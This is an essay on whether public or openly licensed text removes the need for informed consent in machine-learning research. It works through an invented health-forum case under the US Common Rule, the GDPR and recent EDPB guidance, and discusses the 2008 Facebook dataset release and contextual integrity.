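# Does Open-Access Text Remove the Need for Consent in Machine-Learning Research?

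## What counts as open text, and what consent is for

In machine learning, programs learn patterns from examples. Programs that handle language learn from text, and the large language models behind today's chatbots need far more of it than any research team could commission. Researchers therefore reuse text that people wrote for other reasons, such as news articles, encyclopedia entries, product reviews and forum posts, and most of those people never learn of the reuse.

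Medical researchers and psychologists usually ask the people they study for informed consent, which is voluntary agreement to a specific use by someone who knows what it involves and can refuse or withdraw. Researchers who study text often skip this step, reasoning that the text is already public or openly licensed. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller et al., 2026) cites a review of 727 studies of the discussion site Reddit. Only 6.1% of the studies mention consent, and 13.9% mention any ethics review, mostly to record an exemption. The true share that sought consent could be somewhat higher, since some teams may have asked without reporting it. But the paper also finds that social media studies largely argue explicitly that neither consent nor review applies because the data is public.

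### One forum thread, four parties

In one invented case, anyone can read a health forum's threads without an account, and the operators offer the whole archive for download. When they join, members agree to release their posts under a Creative Commons licence, one of a set of standard copyright licences. This one lets anyone copy, change and share the posts if they credit the writer. In one thread, a member describes a sister's diagnosis, her weeks in hospital and the family's quarrel over what to do next. A research team downloads the thread along with thousands of others and pays people to label each post for distress, to train a program to recognise distress in new posts.

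The member who wrote the post is the text author. They were asking people in the same position for advice or company, and they have an interest in what else happens to their words and in not being traced through them. Deleting the username does little to prevent tracing. Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021) point out in *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'* that long excerpts of text are almost impossible to anonymise, because a web search can lead from the wording back to the writer.

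The sister is a third party, someone described in another person's text. She posted nothing and accepted no terms, but her diagnosis is in the dataset, and anyone who identifies the writer has probably identified her too. She may not know the thread exists, in which case she cannot object to it.

The annotators, who read and label the posts, are paid, but the work may upset them because it consists of reading about other people's distress. They are also the only affected people whom the team deals with directly. The researchers want a result they can publish and a dataset that other teams can use to check it, and they are accountable if the project goes wrong. The public also has an interest in the research, since a program that recognises distress might help a moderator reach someone in time.

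Real studies come close to this. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions, which are chatbots for friendship, romance and emotional support. Of these, 139 came from parenting boards, where parents describe their own children, sometimes after reading the child's private chats. Members of the research team labelled posts by hand before switching to a language model. They knew beforehand that the material was distressing and could stop at any point. The team did not seek consent from the people who wrote the posts, because asking was impracticable at that scale and would have meant approaching people, many of them minors, about sensitive disclosures. These reasons concern the people who posted, and Berkane and colleagues give no separate reason for the children described in the parents' posts.

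The sister's position is even clearer in *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026), a study of a Chinese forum for people with lymphoma, a blood cancer, and their families. Of the 337 threads in the final sample, 118 centred on a caregiver. One young caregiver uploaded a parent's radiology report after a chatbot gave a frightening reading of it. The forum is readable without a login, and its terms state that researchers may use registered users' posts, so "no further informed consent was sought". The caregiver accepted those terms by registering, but the parent may never have registered.

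### Three meanings of "open"

People call a text open when it has any of three properties. Publicly accessible text can be read online by anyone without special permission, whatever its copyright status. Open-access data can be downloaded by anyone, though they may not be allowed to reuse or share it. Openly licensed text is text that the copyright holder lets anyone use, change and share for any purpose. The second and third definitions follow *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a 2024 meeting of dataset builders held by Mozilla and EleutherAI. The third definition there follows Open Knowledge's *The Open Definition*, which allows at most a few conditions, such as crediting the source.

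Text can be accessible without being open access. In 2021 anyone could read a public post on Twitter, now X, but the company let researchers share only the posts' identification numbers. A second team that wanted the same dataset had to fetch each post again and could not get those that users had since deleted. Rogers and colleagues explain that users kept more control over their words this way, but other scientists could no longer reproduce the dataset exactly and no one could anonymise it.

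Open-access data can lack an open licence. Dolma, a large text collection from the research institute AI2, is free to download and carries an open licence, and Baack and colleagues report that many people therefore take it to be openly licensed. But the licence covers only the collection as a whole, and the texts inside keep whatever terms they had before. The difference matters because the stricter sense of "open" leaves researchers with much less text to work on. In *Dynaword*, Enevoldsen, Jensen and colleagues (2025) count about 26 billion Danish tokens (words or pieces of words) in the open-access collection FineWeb and 4.8 billion in their own openly licensed collection, the largest of its kind in the language.

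The legal right to reuse a text does not guarantee access to the file either. Google scanned a large share of the world's digitised books, including many in the public domain, which need no licence because copyright no longer applies. Readers can see some of them on Google Books, but Baack and colleagues note that nobody can get unrestricted bulk access even to the books Google believes are in the public domain. The Open Data Handbook treats permission and access as separate conditions, requiring open data to have an open licence and to be available in bulk, in machine-readable form, for no more than the cost of reproduction.

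The invented forum thread has all three properties, so it is about as favourable a case for skipping consent as one could build. If it still poses a problem, the cause cannot be a missing licence or a login page. Only the last property depends on a decision by anyone connected with the text. The copyright holder makes that decision, and the sister holds no copyright in a post about her.

### What informed consent consists of

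According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is one person's agreement to another person's doing a certain thing to them, under a certain description of that thing. A patient who agrees to a doctor's touch as part of a cancer examination has agreed to it only for that purpose, so the same touch for another purpose would need a new agreement.

Such agreement must meet four conditions to count as informed. The researcher must first explain the procedure, its purpose, its risks and its expected benefits. The person must then understand the explanation. Even after a plain one, participants in clinical trials regularly overestimate what the trial will do for them. The person must also agree voluntarily, without threats or rewards so large that they cloud judgment. Finally, they must be able to withdraw at any time. The annotators in the example could give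 informed consent without much difficulty. The team can show them sample posts, check that they understand what a full day of such posts is like, and let them quit without losing the pay they have earned.

The consent requirement grew out of abuses in medicine. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to Nazi experiments on concentration-camp prisoners, made voluntary consent "absolutely essential". In the United States, government doctors in the Tuskegee study left the syphilis of poor Black men untreated for decades. A national commission later issued the Belmont Report of 1979, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission based consent on a principle of respect for persons. It also asked researchers, under a second principle of beneficence, to weigh risks to a subject's family as well as to the subject, so the report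 covers the sister's interests even though nobody would have asked for her consent.

### What consent is for

Philosophers have offered at least seven justifications for the requirement, and three of them carry over to text most readily.

Consent protects people from harm because participants usually know their own interests better than a researcher does and care about them more. This works only where the individual can judge the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of studies that use anonymised health records, where the main risk is a data breach. Few patients could assess that risk, so good security may protect them better than asking for consent would. A defender of open text can make the same argument, but it is weaker for open text because three paragraphs in someone's own words are much easier to trace than a health record without a name.

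Consent also gives people control over what others do with them, whether or not harm follows. The standard example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Doctors respect the refusal although it endangers the patient's health, so protection cannot be consent's only purpose. Similarly, the forum member might object to helping an insurer build a distress detector, and be right to want a say, even if nobody ever traces the post to them.

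The third purpose of consent is to protect trust. Research depends on people continuing to cooperate, and a health forum depends on members continuing to post frankly. But if trust were the only reason to ask for consent, a researcher who would never be caught would not need to ask. Most people think a secret violation still wrongs the person concerned, so trust is at most part of the reason.

A substitute for consent may serve some of these purposes but not others. Paraphrasing quotations and removing names helps protect text authors, and perhaps maintains trust, but it gives them no control because they still have no say. Much of the disagreement over open text seems to come from people having different purposes in mind. One side points to its safeguards while the other objects that no one asked the text authors, and each considers the other's answer irrelevant.

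According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, full consent also becomes more necessary as an intervention grows riskier, more consequential, more controversial or more intimate, and as the person carrying it out has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. Public availability is not on this list, though the list was written with medicine in mind. US rules already waive consent for some studies of minimal risk. One could therefore agree that a study of film reviews needs no consent but deny that this is because the reviews are public.

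### The argument under test

Researchers seldom spell out the case for skipping consent. Put as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Anyone may read the text.
2. What anyone may read, researchers may study without asking.
3. An open licence is itself permission.
4. So no consent is needed.

The premises support two arguments for the conclusion, and a critic has to rebut both. The first uses only premises 1 and 2 and does not depend on a licence. It is the only one open to Berkane and colleagues, who took their posts from an archive that attaches no licence. The second uses premise 3 to argue that the copyright holder has already agreed. However, the conclusion covers more people than the premises do, because a licence from the text's author does not give the sister's permission or change what the annotators agreed to.

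Premise 1 is factual, and checking who can access the text settles it. It is usually true, though the writer may not know the text is public. Researchers who post papers on the repository arXiv generally also upload the source files, and arXiv makes these public, including private comments the writers forgot to delete. Pennekamp and colleagues report that this surprises many of these researchers.

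The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is supported by two comparisons in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics*. The first likens an open forum to a public park, where a researcher may watch people without asking each of them. The second likens a post to a published book, which anyone may study without the author's consent. The main reply, found in the same entry, is that visibility does not necessarily imply consent, because people have different expectations of privacy even in open spaces online. Another weakness of the park comparison is that an observer in a park does not usually leave with a searchable copy of everything people said there. The evidence on this premise consists of laws, the rules of ethics review boards (committees that decide whether research on people may go ahead), surveys of what users expect, and the quality of the comparisons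 themselves.

Researchers' behavior is also evidence, and many who rely on premise 2 do not follow it to its full consequences. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026), a study of posts on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, withholds the verbatim comments because gathering and redistributing public posts can create its own privacy risks. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' Reddit posts, the institution ruled that the work was not human-subjects research. The researchers wrote that concerns about consent and context remained, and they paraphrased their quotations. Berkane and colleagues withheld both the posts and their labels because a list linking identifiable posts to emotional disclosure would make it easier to profile individual teenagers. The same would hold for the forum thread. The text author published an account of a sister's illness,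 but the team was the first to publish the label "severely distressed."

Premise 3 needs evidence about the wording of licences, copyright law, and whether the person who granted the licence had the right to do so. The conclusion needs another kind of evidence, about what personal information remains in open datasets and how the work affects the people who read them.

Some researchers reach the same conclusion by a different argument. *A Blue Start* (2025) presents a dataset of who follows whom on Bluesky, a social network that can be read without an account. Two ethics review boards waived consent for it, and the paper says that asking every user for consent would arguably threaten privacy more than collecting the data did. Like Berkane and colleagues' point about contacting minors, this argument concerns the drawbacks of asking. It could be sound even if premise 2 is false, but researchers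 have to make the case for each study. It is much stronger for a network of millions of accounts than for a team that wants to quote one member's post about a sister and could message that member.

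## When the law and research rules require consent

Premise 2 of that argument, that researchers may study anything the public can read without asking, is close to being law in the United States. Researchers in the European Union can often work without consent too, but they need another legal ground for using the text, and they usually owe people an explanation that American researchers do not. The invented forum thread illustrates the difference, because a single post contains the words of a member who chose to publish them and the diagnosis of a sister who did not choose to make it public.

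### The thread under the Common Rule

The main US rules on research with people are called the Common Rule because many federal agencies share them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) contains these rules, which apply to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. A company that uses its own money to train a model on forum posts therefore usually falls outside them, whatever the posts contain. Suppose the forum team works at a university and has a federal grant.

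An ethics review board would first ask whether the study has any human subjects. A human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator" either obtains information by intervening or interacting, or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information. The words "about whom" cover both the member who wrote the post and the sister, but the rule doesn't protect the sister if she has died of her illness. Downloading an archive involves no contact with the people in it, so the team doesn't interact with either of them, though it does interact with its annotators. Whether the member and the sister are human subjects therefore depends on whether the thread contains identifiable private information.

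The definition of private information covers behaviour in a setting where a person "can reasonably expect that no observation or recording is taking place". It also covers information, such as a medical record, that someone has given for a specific purpose and "can reasonably expect will not be made public". The member posted on a site that anyone can read, so they could hardly have expected either. What they wrote about themselves is probably not private, in which case they are not a human subject of the study and the question of consent does not arise.

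The sister's case is less clear. She described her symptoms to doctors to get treatment, and she could reasonably expect the conversation to stay off a public forum. Her diagnosis is arguably still private information about her, even though the post is not private for its writer. The rule has no provision for information that someone else made public, and two boards could reasonably disagree about this case.

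Private information also has to be identifiable, meaning that the subject's identity "is or may readily be ascertained by the investigator". The team has deleted the usernames, but anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and may find the original thread. Whether that counts as "readily" is an open question. Federal agencies had to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable private information" within a year of the revised rule, and at least every four years after that, with the help of experts in re-identification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have neither done so nor issued formal guidance on internet research.

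If the board decides that the sister's diagnosis is both private and identifiable, the study counts as human-subjects research. But the rule exempts secondary use of such information if it is "publicly available". The diagnosis can be both private and publicly available because she expected it to stay private and someone else published it. The exemption therefore matters most for people who had no say in the publication.

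The rule's list of definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations does not include "publicly available." The exemption does not depend on who published the information, why they published it, or how much harm the research could do. It also covers information about children, so a 13-year-old's post is treated the same as an adult's.

The rule can be stricter for a researcher who watches people in a park than for one who downloads a public forum, even though the park comparison is one of the main supports for premise 2. Where the park study counts as human-subjects research, the exemption for observing public behaviour has conditions. The records must not readily identify anyone, or their disclosure must pose no reasonable risk to people's reputation, finances, job prospects or legal position. If the records meet neither condition, a board must check that the team will protect privacy. The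 researcher who downloads the forum does not have to meet any of these conditions.

### When the exemption fails

Now suppose the forum admits only patients and their families, and a member gave the archive to the team. The posts are not publicly available in any ordinary sense, and members have a much stronger claim that they expected privacy.

The team could still try a different exemption, for research in which the investigator records the information so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, and does not re-identify or contact them. Word-for-word posts fit this exemption poorly if outsiders can trace them, though tracing is harder when search engines cannot reach the forum. Strangely, the ban on contact also gives the team a reason not to ask members for permission, because messaging them to ask would rule out the exemption.

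If no exemption applies, the board has to review the study. It must find that the team has kept risks as low as sound research allows, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that the team will seek informed consent unless the board waives it. For a study like this one, section 46.116(f) of the rule allows a waiver only if all of the following hold:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
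2. The team could not practicably carry out the research without the waiver.
3. If the research uses identifiable private information, the team could not practicably use it in a form that does not identify people.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Where appropriate, the team will give subjects relevant information afterwards.

Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. A team that keeps the posts on a secure server and publishes only statistics can probably meet that standard. A team that wants to release the posts with a distress label on each one will find it much harder. Getting consent may well be impracticable if the team has to track down thousands of members, many of whom have abandoned their accounts, but it is practicable to message one member whose post the team wants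 to quote. The team can easily inform people afterwards by posting a notice on the forum about the study and its results.

A waiver removes the need for consent but not for review, so someone outside the research team has at least considered the sister. The exemption for publicly available information removes the need for both. The Common Rule therefore supports premise 2 almost entirely in the case of the original, open forum.

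### Is public text low-risk text?

In 2016, while the agencies were revising the rule, Metcalf and Crawford's *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* challenged the assumption behind this exemption. US regulators assumed that research on public data poses only minimal risk because the information is already available. Metcalf and Crawford argue that the risk comes from what researchers do with the data, especially what they combine it with. Several datasets that are harmless separately can together reveal intimate details about one person.

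Their main example is a study by Hauge and colleagues, published the same year, that tried to identify the anonymous street artist Banksy. The researchers used geographic profiling, a statistical method for tracing serial offenders. They began with a man whom a newspaper had already named and searched the electoral rolls for his and his wife's past addresses. They added places where he had probably gone to school and played football, then compared all of these with the locations of Banksy's works in London and Bristol. They examined no other candidates. In an ethical note, the researchers wrote that they respected the privacy of the man and his relatives and had "thus only used data in the public domain".

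The researchers said that an independent ethics board had reviewed the study. Metcalf and Crawford had not seen the board's decision but thought it had probably allowed the work because the data was public. The example refutes the idea that public data can do no further harm. It is a weaker guide to machine learning in general, since few teams set out to reveal a particular person's identity. The closest parallel in the forum study is the distress label that the team adds to each post. The rule's definition of a human subject includes someone about whom a researcher "generates" identifiable private information, which might cover such a label. It is unclear whether the exemption for public information would then apply.

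Metcalf and Crawford also object that the regulations deal only with harm to individuals. If an insurer used the forum study to raise premiums for everyone with the sister's illness, patients who had never posted would pay more too. A US board would probably not consider this harm, because under the rule boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the study.

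The usual reply is that reviewing all research on public text would be very burdensome and protect almost nobody. Metcalf and Crawford themselves report decades of complaints about the burden of review. Social scientists objected to the first drafts of the Common Rule because the drafts subjected sociologists' interviews to the same scrutiny as medical experiments. Later critics complained that regulators applied the rules differently to similar cases and caused expensive delays. Others thought the rules should not apply to online writing at all. Bassett and O'Riordan argued in 2002 that internet research is about cultural texts, which puts it closer to history or biography than to experiments on people. Consent requirements can also protect the wrong people. Duster and colleagues warned in 1979 that these requirements could rule out work such as a field study of racial discrimination in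 housing, which depended on interviewing landlords.

These are good reasons not to send every study of film reviews or encyclopedia articles to a full board. The review of Reddit research mentioned earlier covered 727 studies of a single website, and most university boards know much more about medicine and psychology than about text. But these reasons are weaker against a quick check for risky cases. The Common Rule already has a limited form of review for some surveys and interviews that identify people, and the agencies could extend it to sensitive public text. Carpenter and Dittrich, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, proposed in 2012 that boards ask less about consent and more about potential harm, and think in terms of "human harming research". Under such a test, a board would pass film reviews in minutes but would at least look properly at the forum thread. The revised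 rule instead kept an exemption for public information.

### The thread under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any use of personal data, its term for information about a living person, whether or not the use is research. It has no general exemption for information that is already public. The member's post and the sister's diagnosis are personal data as long as someone could reasonably trace them to the people concerned. Deleting the usernames does not change that if a web search leads back to the thread.

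Under the GDPR, an organisation needs at least one of six legal bases to use personal data: the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or legitimate interests. Consent has no priority over the others. Public availability is not a legal basis, so a team that writes "the data was public" in its paper has not yet named one.

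A public university will usually rely on its public-interest task of doing research, which must be based in EU or national law. Public authorities cannot use legitimate interests as a legal basis for their official tasks. A company or private institute can generally use legitimate interests, and this is its most likely basis. An ethics review board may ask for consent under its own rules even if the GDPR does not require it.

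The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted its final guidance on legitimate interests on 10 November 2026. *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) warns organisations not to choose this legal basis just because it seems less demanding than the others. The test has three parts, and a project that fails any of them cannot rely on legitimate interests.

The organisation must first have a legitimate interest, meaning one that is lawful, clearly stated and real at the time. A private institute that wants to help moderators notice people in distress has one. The institute must also need the personal data for that purpose. If fewer threads or invented posts would work just as well, it must use those instead. Finally, it must weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data, considering what they could reasonably expect, how the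 use could affect them and what safeguards it has added. It should do and document all this before it collects any data.

For the forum thread, the weighing could go either way. Members could have known that the operators offer the archive for download, which makes research use less surprising, though the operators' Creative Commons licence settles only a copyright question. Against that, the posts concern illness and are easy to trace, and the sister could not have expected any of this. An institute probably has a fair chance of passing if it keeps the posts to itself, but a poor chance if it republishes them with distress labels.

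The GDPR gives researchers some concessions. Cuatrecasas' *Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions longer storage and reuse for related projects. The GDPR also treats research as compatible with whatever purpose the data first served, so a study is not ruled out just because members posted to get advice. In return, the team must apply safeguards, such as collecting no more than it needs and replacing names with codes where it can. The team also still needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases, because the concessions do not add a seventh.

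The Board published draft guidelines on scientific research in April 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB guidelines on the use of personal data in scientific research* (2026), they cover academic, public-sector and commercial research, including work that uses AI, large datasets or reused personal data. They do not specifically address health data, which is the hardest part of the forum case. The consultation ran until 25 June, and the guidelines still appear to be a draft.

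### Notice and health data

A team that does not need consent under the GDPR must still tell people that it has their data, what it is doing with the data and on what legal basis, normally within a month. It does not have to contact each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and the GDPR lists scientific research as a field where this may happen.

The Board explains this exception in another draft, its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026. Web scraping is the automated copying of information from websites. The draft covers only private entities, and only generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or sound. It does not apply to a public university or, strictly speaking, to a program that only recognises distress. But the GDPR's duty to inform applies in both cases,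 so the Board's examples are still useful.

PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) describes two cases. A developer that collects twenty years of forum and social media posts without direct identifiers need not write to everyone, but one that trains a model on two years of discussion among a closed group of 5,000 people must write to them if it has their names and email addresses. The invented forum falls between these cases. The archive may contain no email addresses, but if the site has private messages, the team could easily reach active members. It could reach the sister only through the member.

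An organisation that does not message people individually must still publish a privacy notice. *Caught in the web*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, adds that the organisation should decide separately for each dataset whether the exception applies, and list its sources as fully as possible. A member who finds the notice can object to the use of their posts, but few members of a health forum are likely to read research institutes' privacy pages.

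The GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of data, which include health, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The team needs such an exception as well as a legal basis. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers research based on EU or national law, so the rules differ between countries. A third covers data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public".

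This exception depends as much on who published the text as on whether it is public. The member may well have made their own distress manifestly public. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice required a clear choice to open the information to an unlimited number of people, and posting on a forum that is plainly open to all could qualify. The sister made no such choice, and the member could not make it for her, so the team has to find another exception that covers her diagnosis. Under the Common Rule, it made no difference who had published the diagnosis.

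Companies that scrape millions of pages cannot check each one for health information in advance. For them, the EDPB suggests drawing on a 2019 ruling on search engines, *GC and Others*, in which the Court applied the prohibition to the operator "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A developer that collects health data by accident might benefit from the same reasoning if it takes measures to keep such data out. The forum team could not rely on this reasoning because it chose to collect data from a health forum. The analogy is also shaky because removing one person's data from a trained model is harder than removing a single search result. The Board concedes this, and National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes its candour.

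### Scraping without consent

In the scraping guidelines, the Board concludes that consent will rarely work as a legal basis, because developers usually have no relationship with the people whose data they collect and cannot realistically ask each of them. As PPC Land reports, the Board holds that people do not consent to scraping for AI training by putting personal data on an open web page. The absence of a robots.txt file, in which website owners list what automated programs should leave alone, is not consent either. The Board still leaves developers free to rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis.

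The outcome then depends largely on what users could expect. They can reasonably expect AI developers to collect their posts if the platform is open to everyone, allows scraping and warns them about it, but not if it blocks scrapers and forbids the use of its data for AI. In one of the draft's examples, a company that builds a voice generator from public recordings, with no added protection for the speakers, cannot rely on legitimate interests. The developer of a text-based system generally can if it uses only freely accessible sources that people manifestly made public, respects EU copyright rules, guards against the model reproducing its training data, and discloses the sources.

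Developers who download a ready-made dataset are still bound by these rules. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the draft guidelines apply equally to organisations that acquire data someone else has scraped. In principle each organisation is responsible for its own use, so a company that trains on an open-access collection needs its own legal basis, even if the collection's builders chose theirs carefully.

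On 30 October 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, urged the Board to make its draft firmer about when scraping for AI training is illegal, which EPIC thinks is nearly always. It also objected that the draft leaves out data brokers, who scrape data and sell it without training models themselves. The draft's advice on choosing sources and assessing risks before scraping would then not reach many of the people who scrape.

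EPIC seems right about the gap, which may affect more than brokers. It could also affect a group that scrapes the web to release an open-access dataset but trains no models itself. The GDPR still applies to such a group, but the draft offers it no guidance. The claim that scraping for training is nearly always illegal is harder to defend because the test depends so much on the details of each case.

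The consultation closed on the day EPIC published its comments. In mid-November, the EDPB consultation page still listed only version 1.0, so developers should expect the text to change.

### The Digital Omnibus

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

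The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. A team that had stripped the usernames from a forum archive could then have argued more easily that the GDPR no longer applied. Member states resisted, and in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a first compromise in March that dropped several of the proposed changes. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council's October position keeps the existing definition.

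The Council approved a provision on AI, Article 88bis. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), a protest from lawyer Max Schrems's privacy group, the provision would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest whenever they use personal data "in the context of AI". The Council added references to people's right to object and to the duty to take protective measures, but noyb points out that both apply anyway. White describes the change more mildly, as clarifying the legal ground and the need for safeguards. If noyb's reading is correct, a private developer would hardly have to weigh the sister's interests, but a public university that relies on its public-interest task would gain little.

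The package would also give the GDPR its first definition of scientific research. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) notes that no EU law defines the term in its operative provisions, although copyright law uses it repeatedly. The definition would help decide which projects get the research concessions. In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, Science Europe asks for a definition based on the nature and methods of the work, not on its expected usefulness, so that exploratory studies and attempts to reproduce earlier results would qualify.

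None of this is law yet. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, and on 27 November 2026 Science Europe still described them as upcoming. (The simplification package in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), which Parliament approved in June, concerns a different law.) In early December 2026, the forum thread therefore comes out like this:

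| Text | US Common Rule (federally funded team) | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The member's account of their own distress, on an open forum | Probably not private; exempt in any case. No consent needed | Needs a legal basis, which need not be consent. The "manifestly made public" exception may cover the health data |
| The sister's diagnosis in the same post | Perhaps private, but exempt because it is publicly available. No consent needed | Needs a legal basis and a different health-data exception, such as research law or her explicit consent |
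| The same post in a closed patients' group | Consent or a waiver, unless the team's records do not readily identify anyone | As above, but expectations of privacy weigh more heavily and individual notice is more likely |
| Telling people about the study | No duty if the study is exempt | Individual notice, or at least a public one |

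## Does publishing a text amount to agreeing to its study?

The law often lets a team study the forum thread without asking anyone. Some researchers would add that asking is unnecessary because the member accepted unknown readers by posting on an open page, and a researcher is another unknown reader. If so, publication is already a kind of consent, and premise 2 doesn't depend on the law.

### The case for yes

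Someone who posts on an open page knows, or could easily find out, that they can't choose their readers. Hardly anyone thinks a journalist needs permission to quote the post, or a rival to mock it. It would be odd to require only researchers to ask, since they will probably reduce the post to one row in a table. The comparison with a researcher watching people in a park also suggests that researchers don't need consent.

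Asking for consent can also bias the research. People who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, and a study of online harassment would include very few harassers if it needed their permission. Waiting before asking would also mean losing much of the data. In *Privacy in Public?*, Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya describe returning to samples of tweets they had collected about the 2020 US presidential election. Only 54% were still accessible. Users had deleted about 22%, another 20% came from accounts since suspended, and about 4% came from protected or deactivated accounts. A team seeking consent at that point could hardly have reached the suspended users, who may be just the people a study of misinformation needs.

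A social media company already holds its users' posts and can study them under its own terms. If outsiders needed each user's consent and the company did not, almost no one except the company and its chosen partners could study what happens on the site.

The points about samples and platforms concern how hard it is to ask for consent, so they aren't evidence that anyone gave it. Only the claims about unknown readers and public conduct are relevant to what the member agreed to, and a well-known dispute about Facebook tested both.

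### The Facebook release of 2008

In March 2006, sociologists from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, began downloading the Facebook profiles of an entire first-year class at one American college. Zimmer (2010), in *But the data is already public*, reconstructs the project, which was called "Tastes, Ties, and Time". The class had 1,640 students, 97.4% of whom had profiles, and the team repeated the download each year until 2009. The researchers recorded gender, ethnicity, home state, political views, sexual interests, college major, friendships and cultural tastes. The college also supplied names, email addresses and housing records, so the team could compare students' friends on Facebook with the people they lived with. The researchers had permission from Facebook, the college and Harvard's ethics review board, but nobody asked the students for theirs.

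The US National Science Foundation, which partly funded the project, requires data sharing, and the team released the first year's data on 25 September 2008. To protect students' privacy, the team removed names, called the college only an "anonymous, northeastern American university", and planned to hold back the labels for students' cultural tastes until 2011. Anyone who wanted the data had to apply and sign terms that forbade identifying students.

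Anyone could download the codebook, which described the dataset, without an application. It described a private, co-educational college with 1,640 students in the class, and the team had said elsewhere that the college was in New England. Zimmer searched a college database and narrowed the options to seven (his introduction gives 13). The codebook also listed majors such as Organismic and Evolutionary Biology, and only Harvard offered that set of majors. In a video, the lead researcher, Jason Kaufman, had described how first-year students choose the friends they will live with, which matched Harvard's housing lottery. Zimmer identified the college as Harvard within days, without opening the dataset. He didn't try to identify any student, but the codebook showed only one from Montana, one from Wyoming and one who was Nepali.

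Kaufman replied that the dataset held "almost no information that isn't on Facebook". He asked whether someone taking notes in a public square would need the consent of the people they watched.

Zimmer first disputes the claim about Facebook. The team had used student research assistants to download the profiles, and Facebook let users restrict their profiles to people at their own college. According to the team's own codebook, "public" meant visible to the particular assistant who looked. Some students had therefore probably shared their profiles only within Harvard, and the release made the contents available outside it.

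Zimmer also rejects the comparison with the public square. An observer there notices only a few of the people who happen to pass and has to guess their ages. The Facebook team worked from a list of names, followed nearly everyone on it for four years and recorded political views that an observer couldn't learn by watching someone pass. Kaufman had also wondered what a hacker could do with the dataset that they couldn't do on Facebook itself. Zimmer thinks Kaufman was treating privacy only as protection from harm. He prefers the view that moving the students' information out of its intended setting and into a database was an affront to their dignity, whether or not anyone misused it.

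The team stopped approving requests for the data on 8 October 2008. In March 2009 it expected to resume within weeks, but the dataset was still offline in May 2010.

A defender of open text can concede much of this and still point out that anyone can read the forum thread, whereas the profiles restricted to Harvard and the housing records were not public. But the objection to the square still applies, because the forum team also wants the complete archive.

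### The norms of the setting

Zimmer draws on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Orrù explains in *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data 'up for grabs'?* that people share information within social settings, each with norms about who may receive what and on what terms. A doctor may describe a patient's illness to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Judging a new use means asking who shares the information, whom it concerns, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it is shared. On this view, "public" is too crude a category for judging whether a use is acceptable, because open places have norms too.

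The sister presumably told her family about her diagnosis in confidence, and the member posted it on a forum where patients and relatives share experiences to get advice. The research team would then pass it to annotators who are paid to read it. On this theory, the member may well have committed the first breach by posting it. That doesn't make the team's use of it acceptable, since the sister had no more say in that than in the post.

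For the member, the answer depends on the study. A program that helps the forum's own moderators notice people in trouble stays close to what the forum is for, but one that helps an insurer set premiums does not. Orrù mentions two real services similar to the first. Samaritans Radar let Twitter users choose accounts to monitor and alerted them when a post suggested suicidal intent. It closed within days amid widespread criticism. Live for Tomorrow, in New Zealand, was reportedly widely accepted. Public availability can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that Radar's alerts went to anyone who had chosen to watch, including people the poster would never have told.

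Critics object that Nissenbaum derives what people should do from what they already do, which favours old norms over better new ones. They also doubt that people in a setting share its norms, and the reaction to another Facebook study supports this doubt. In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook and academic researchers altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether emotions spread. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, analysed 2,790 reader comments on news articles about the experiment. Some commenters were shocked that Facebook ran experiments at all, while others were surprised that anyone was shocked. Experimenting on users is more intrusive than reading their posts, but disagreement about what Facebook is for would affect reactions to both. Some members of the health forum may similarly think of it as a support group and others as a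 noticeboard.

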